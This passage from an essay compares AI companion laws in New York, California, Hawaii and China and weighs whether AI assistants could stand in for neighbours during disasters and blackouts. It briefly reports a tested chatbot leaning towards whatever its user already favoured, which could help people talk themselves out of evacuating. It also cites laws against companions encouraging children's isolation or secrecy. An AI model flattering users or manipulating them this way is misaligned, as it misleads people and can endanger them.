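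The table compares the three state laws in force with China's rules for companion services. It draws on *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025), *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (State of California, 2025), *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026) and *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

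| Place | In force since | Reminders during use | Anything about users' ties with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | All users: "not a human" notice at the start and every three hours | No |
| California | January 2026 | Known minors: reminder to take a break every three hours | No |
| Hawaii | July 2026 | Known minors: a permanent AI label, or hourly reminders to take a break | Not directly, but the companion may not discourage minors from leaving |
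| China | July 2026 | Users who show signs of dependence: notice after every two hours of use | Yes |

Reminders that a companion is artificial probably do little for local ties. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people knew they were talking to an AI and still felt less lonely. Many users would also never see reminders that appear only after three hours in one sitting. Brookings puts average use of Character.AI in 2024 at 93 minutes a day, and the users surveyed for *Living with AI Companions* reported far less. Hawaii doesn't require a company to suggest breaks if it displays a permanent label.

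China's rules go furthest. Providers must not design a service to replace real social interaction, or damage users' real relationships by indulging them too much or making them emotionally dependent. Either violation seems hard for a regulator to prove. A company could reply that its users already had few friends, which the year-long surveys suggest is often true. Fines for serious cases run from about $1,500 to $15,000, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The rules also require guidance and risk warnings for older users, who are the most likely to die in many disasters.

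More American provisions on users' relationships with other people take effect in 2027, nearly all of them for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Under *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), a companion may not encourage minors to isolate themselves, keep their conversations secret or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults. A version of the bill behind Washington's law (Washington State Legislature) lists outputs designed to promote "isolation from family or friends" among manipulative techniques.

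These provisions stop a chatbot from pushing children away from other people, but don't require it to encourage them to spend time together. New York's might even make that encouragement harder, because it bars companions from using personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This could make a chatbot less likely to seem more attentive than friends who forget things. But if a child mentioned a quarrel with a classmate on Monday, the chatbot couldn't ask on Thursday whether the two had made up.

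The law that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September includes time limits for minors' use of chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The version that went to a committee hearing on 1 July would by default have limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could have changed the setting (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*). The law may also affect adults, because companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). If some companies limited everyone's time and others didn't, researchers could compare how much their users' contact with people changed after the limits began.

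These laws mostly do not cover AI that replaces help people used to get from each other. China's rules leave out work assistants and services that answer factual questions. New York's first companion law leaves out systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. An assistant that answers the questions people used to ask their neighbours may therefore break no rule, even if many local ties lapse as a result.

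### Doing neighbours' work in a disaster

If AI did weaken local ties, it could make up for the loss by doing what neighbours do in an emergency. No study seems to have compared deaths, losses or recovery among people with and without an AI's help in a disaster. The case that AI could replace neighbours therefore depends on how well it suits each task.

An assistant can warn people that their street is in the evacuation zone and tell them which road out is open, provided that it has the latest official information. But the California committee describes hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods in an AI's output, as a persistent problem. Neighbours make mistakes too, but a popular assistant's mistake could mislead people along a whole coast instead of on one street. An agreeable assistant might also help people talk themselves into staying home during a hurricane, since the ordinary chatbot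 that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards whatever its user already favoured.

Translation is a stronger case. A newly arrived family can photograph an evacuation notice and read it in their own language within seconds, even if the only bilingual person in their building is at work. AI translation may also add to local ties, because it lets households without a common language talk to each other before a flood as well as during it.

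Survivors fill in claims forms later, usually when the power is back and they have time to check an assistant's answers. An assistant can explain what a policy covers, list the documents an insurer wants and draft an appeal at any hour, better than most neighbours could. A neighbour can add local knowledge, such as that the insurer first refused the claim for the house next door but paid after a second inspection. Help with a form also cannot replace the informal insurance that neighbours provide. The baker in Rikuzentakata, for example, needed suppliers who would waive their bills.

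It is harder to judge how well AI could check on isolated people. In 1999, Chicago officials phoned older residents and sent people to knock on doors. An AI could make thousands of such calls at once, but somebody would still have to visit those who didn't answer. Suppose it calls 10,000 older people in a heat wave and 3% don't pick up. Thirty visitors could check on those 300 people in a day, at ten visits each. But if the phone network had failed in half the city, the AI couldn't reach 5,000 people, and another 150 wouldn't pick up. The same visitors would need more than 17 days to see all 5,150, and they could no longer tell from the list who was likely to be in trouble.

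China's rules include a version of this check. If a companion service detects a threat to a user's life, the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This could save somebody who tells a companion that they feel faint and confused in the heat. But if the contact is a son who lives 500 miles away, he has to know a neighbour he can ring.

A chatbot's limits are clearest in physical rescue. It can talk someone through stopping bleeding or lifting a person safely, but it can't do the lifting itself, which people who couldn't walk needed in Tohoku. Better information might bring a fire crew sooner, though after an earthquake crews are needed in many places at once.

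Finding shelter depends partly on information, and an assistant can find the nearest centre with free beds, or one that takes dogs. It could also match families with people who have spare rooms, but those people have to be willing to take in strangers. A family who already knows the household up the hill can ask to stay there.

AI's help may be easiest to overrate in bargaining with the authorities. AI can help a resident with no contacts at the council write it a clear, well-argued letter, but once officials receive hundreds of such letters, each is likely to count for less. The residents of Village de L'Est got their electricity back as an organised community that was visibly returning, and a letter can't substitute for that. In Kobe, the city would clear a condominium's debris only if every owner signed up. An AI mediator might have found terms that most owners liked, but the last holdout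 would still have needed persuading, perhaps by someone who had known him for years.

### When the power and the network fail

Nearly all of this assumes that people can reach the AI. Around midday on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and many homes had none until late that night or the next morning. Mobile networks failed in many places as backup batteries ran down, and people turned to battery-powered and car radios for news. An assistant in a distant data centre may keep running through such a blackout, but people without a signal can't use it.

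Some smaller models run on the phone itself, so they could keep translating or giving first-aid advice without a connection until the battery died. They couldn't receive updates, such as a change to the evacuation route. Spare batteries and satellite links can reduce these problems, mostly for people who bought them in advance.

Ties with neighbours need no electricity, although an outage makes a neighbour on the twelfth floor harder to reach if the lift has stopped. Someone who has let those ties lapse because an assistant answered all their questions loses the assistant when the network fails, and has to ask a neighbour they don't know for help. The neighbour will probably help, since most people help a stranger in urgent need, but won't know that the person's oxygen machine has an hour of battery left unless the person can get to the neighbour's door.

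AI can still be useful before the power goes out. A residents' group could use it to draft a questionnaire about who needs help on the stairs, translate it into the six languages spoken in the building and turn the answers into a one-page plan. Residents could still use a printed copy in a blackout. If they took the questionnaire door to door themselves, they would also meet the people listed in the plan.
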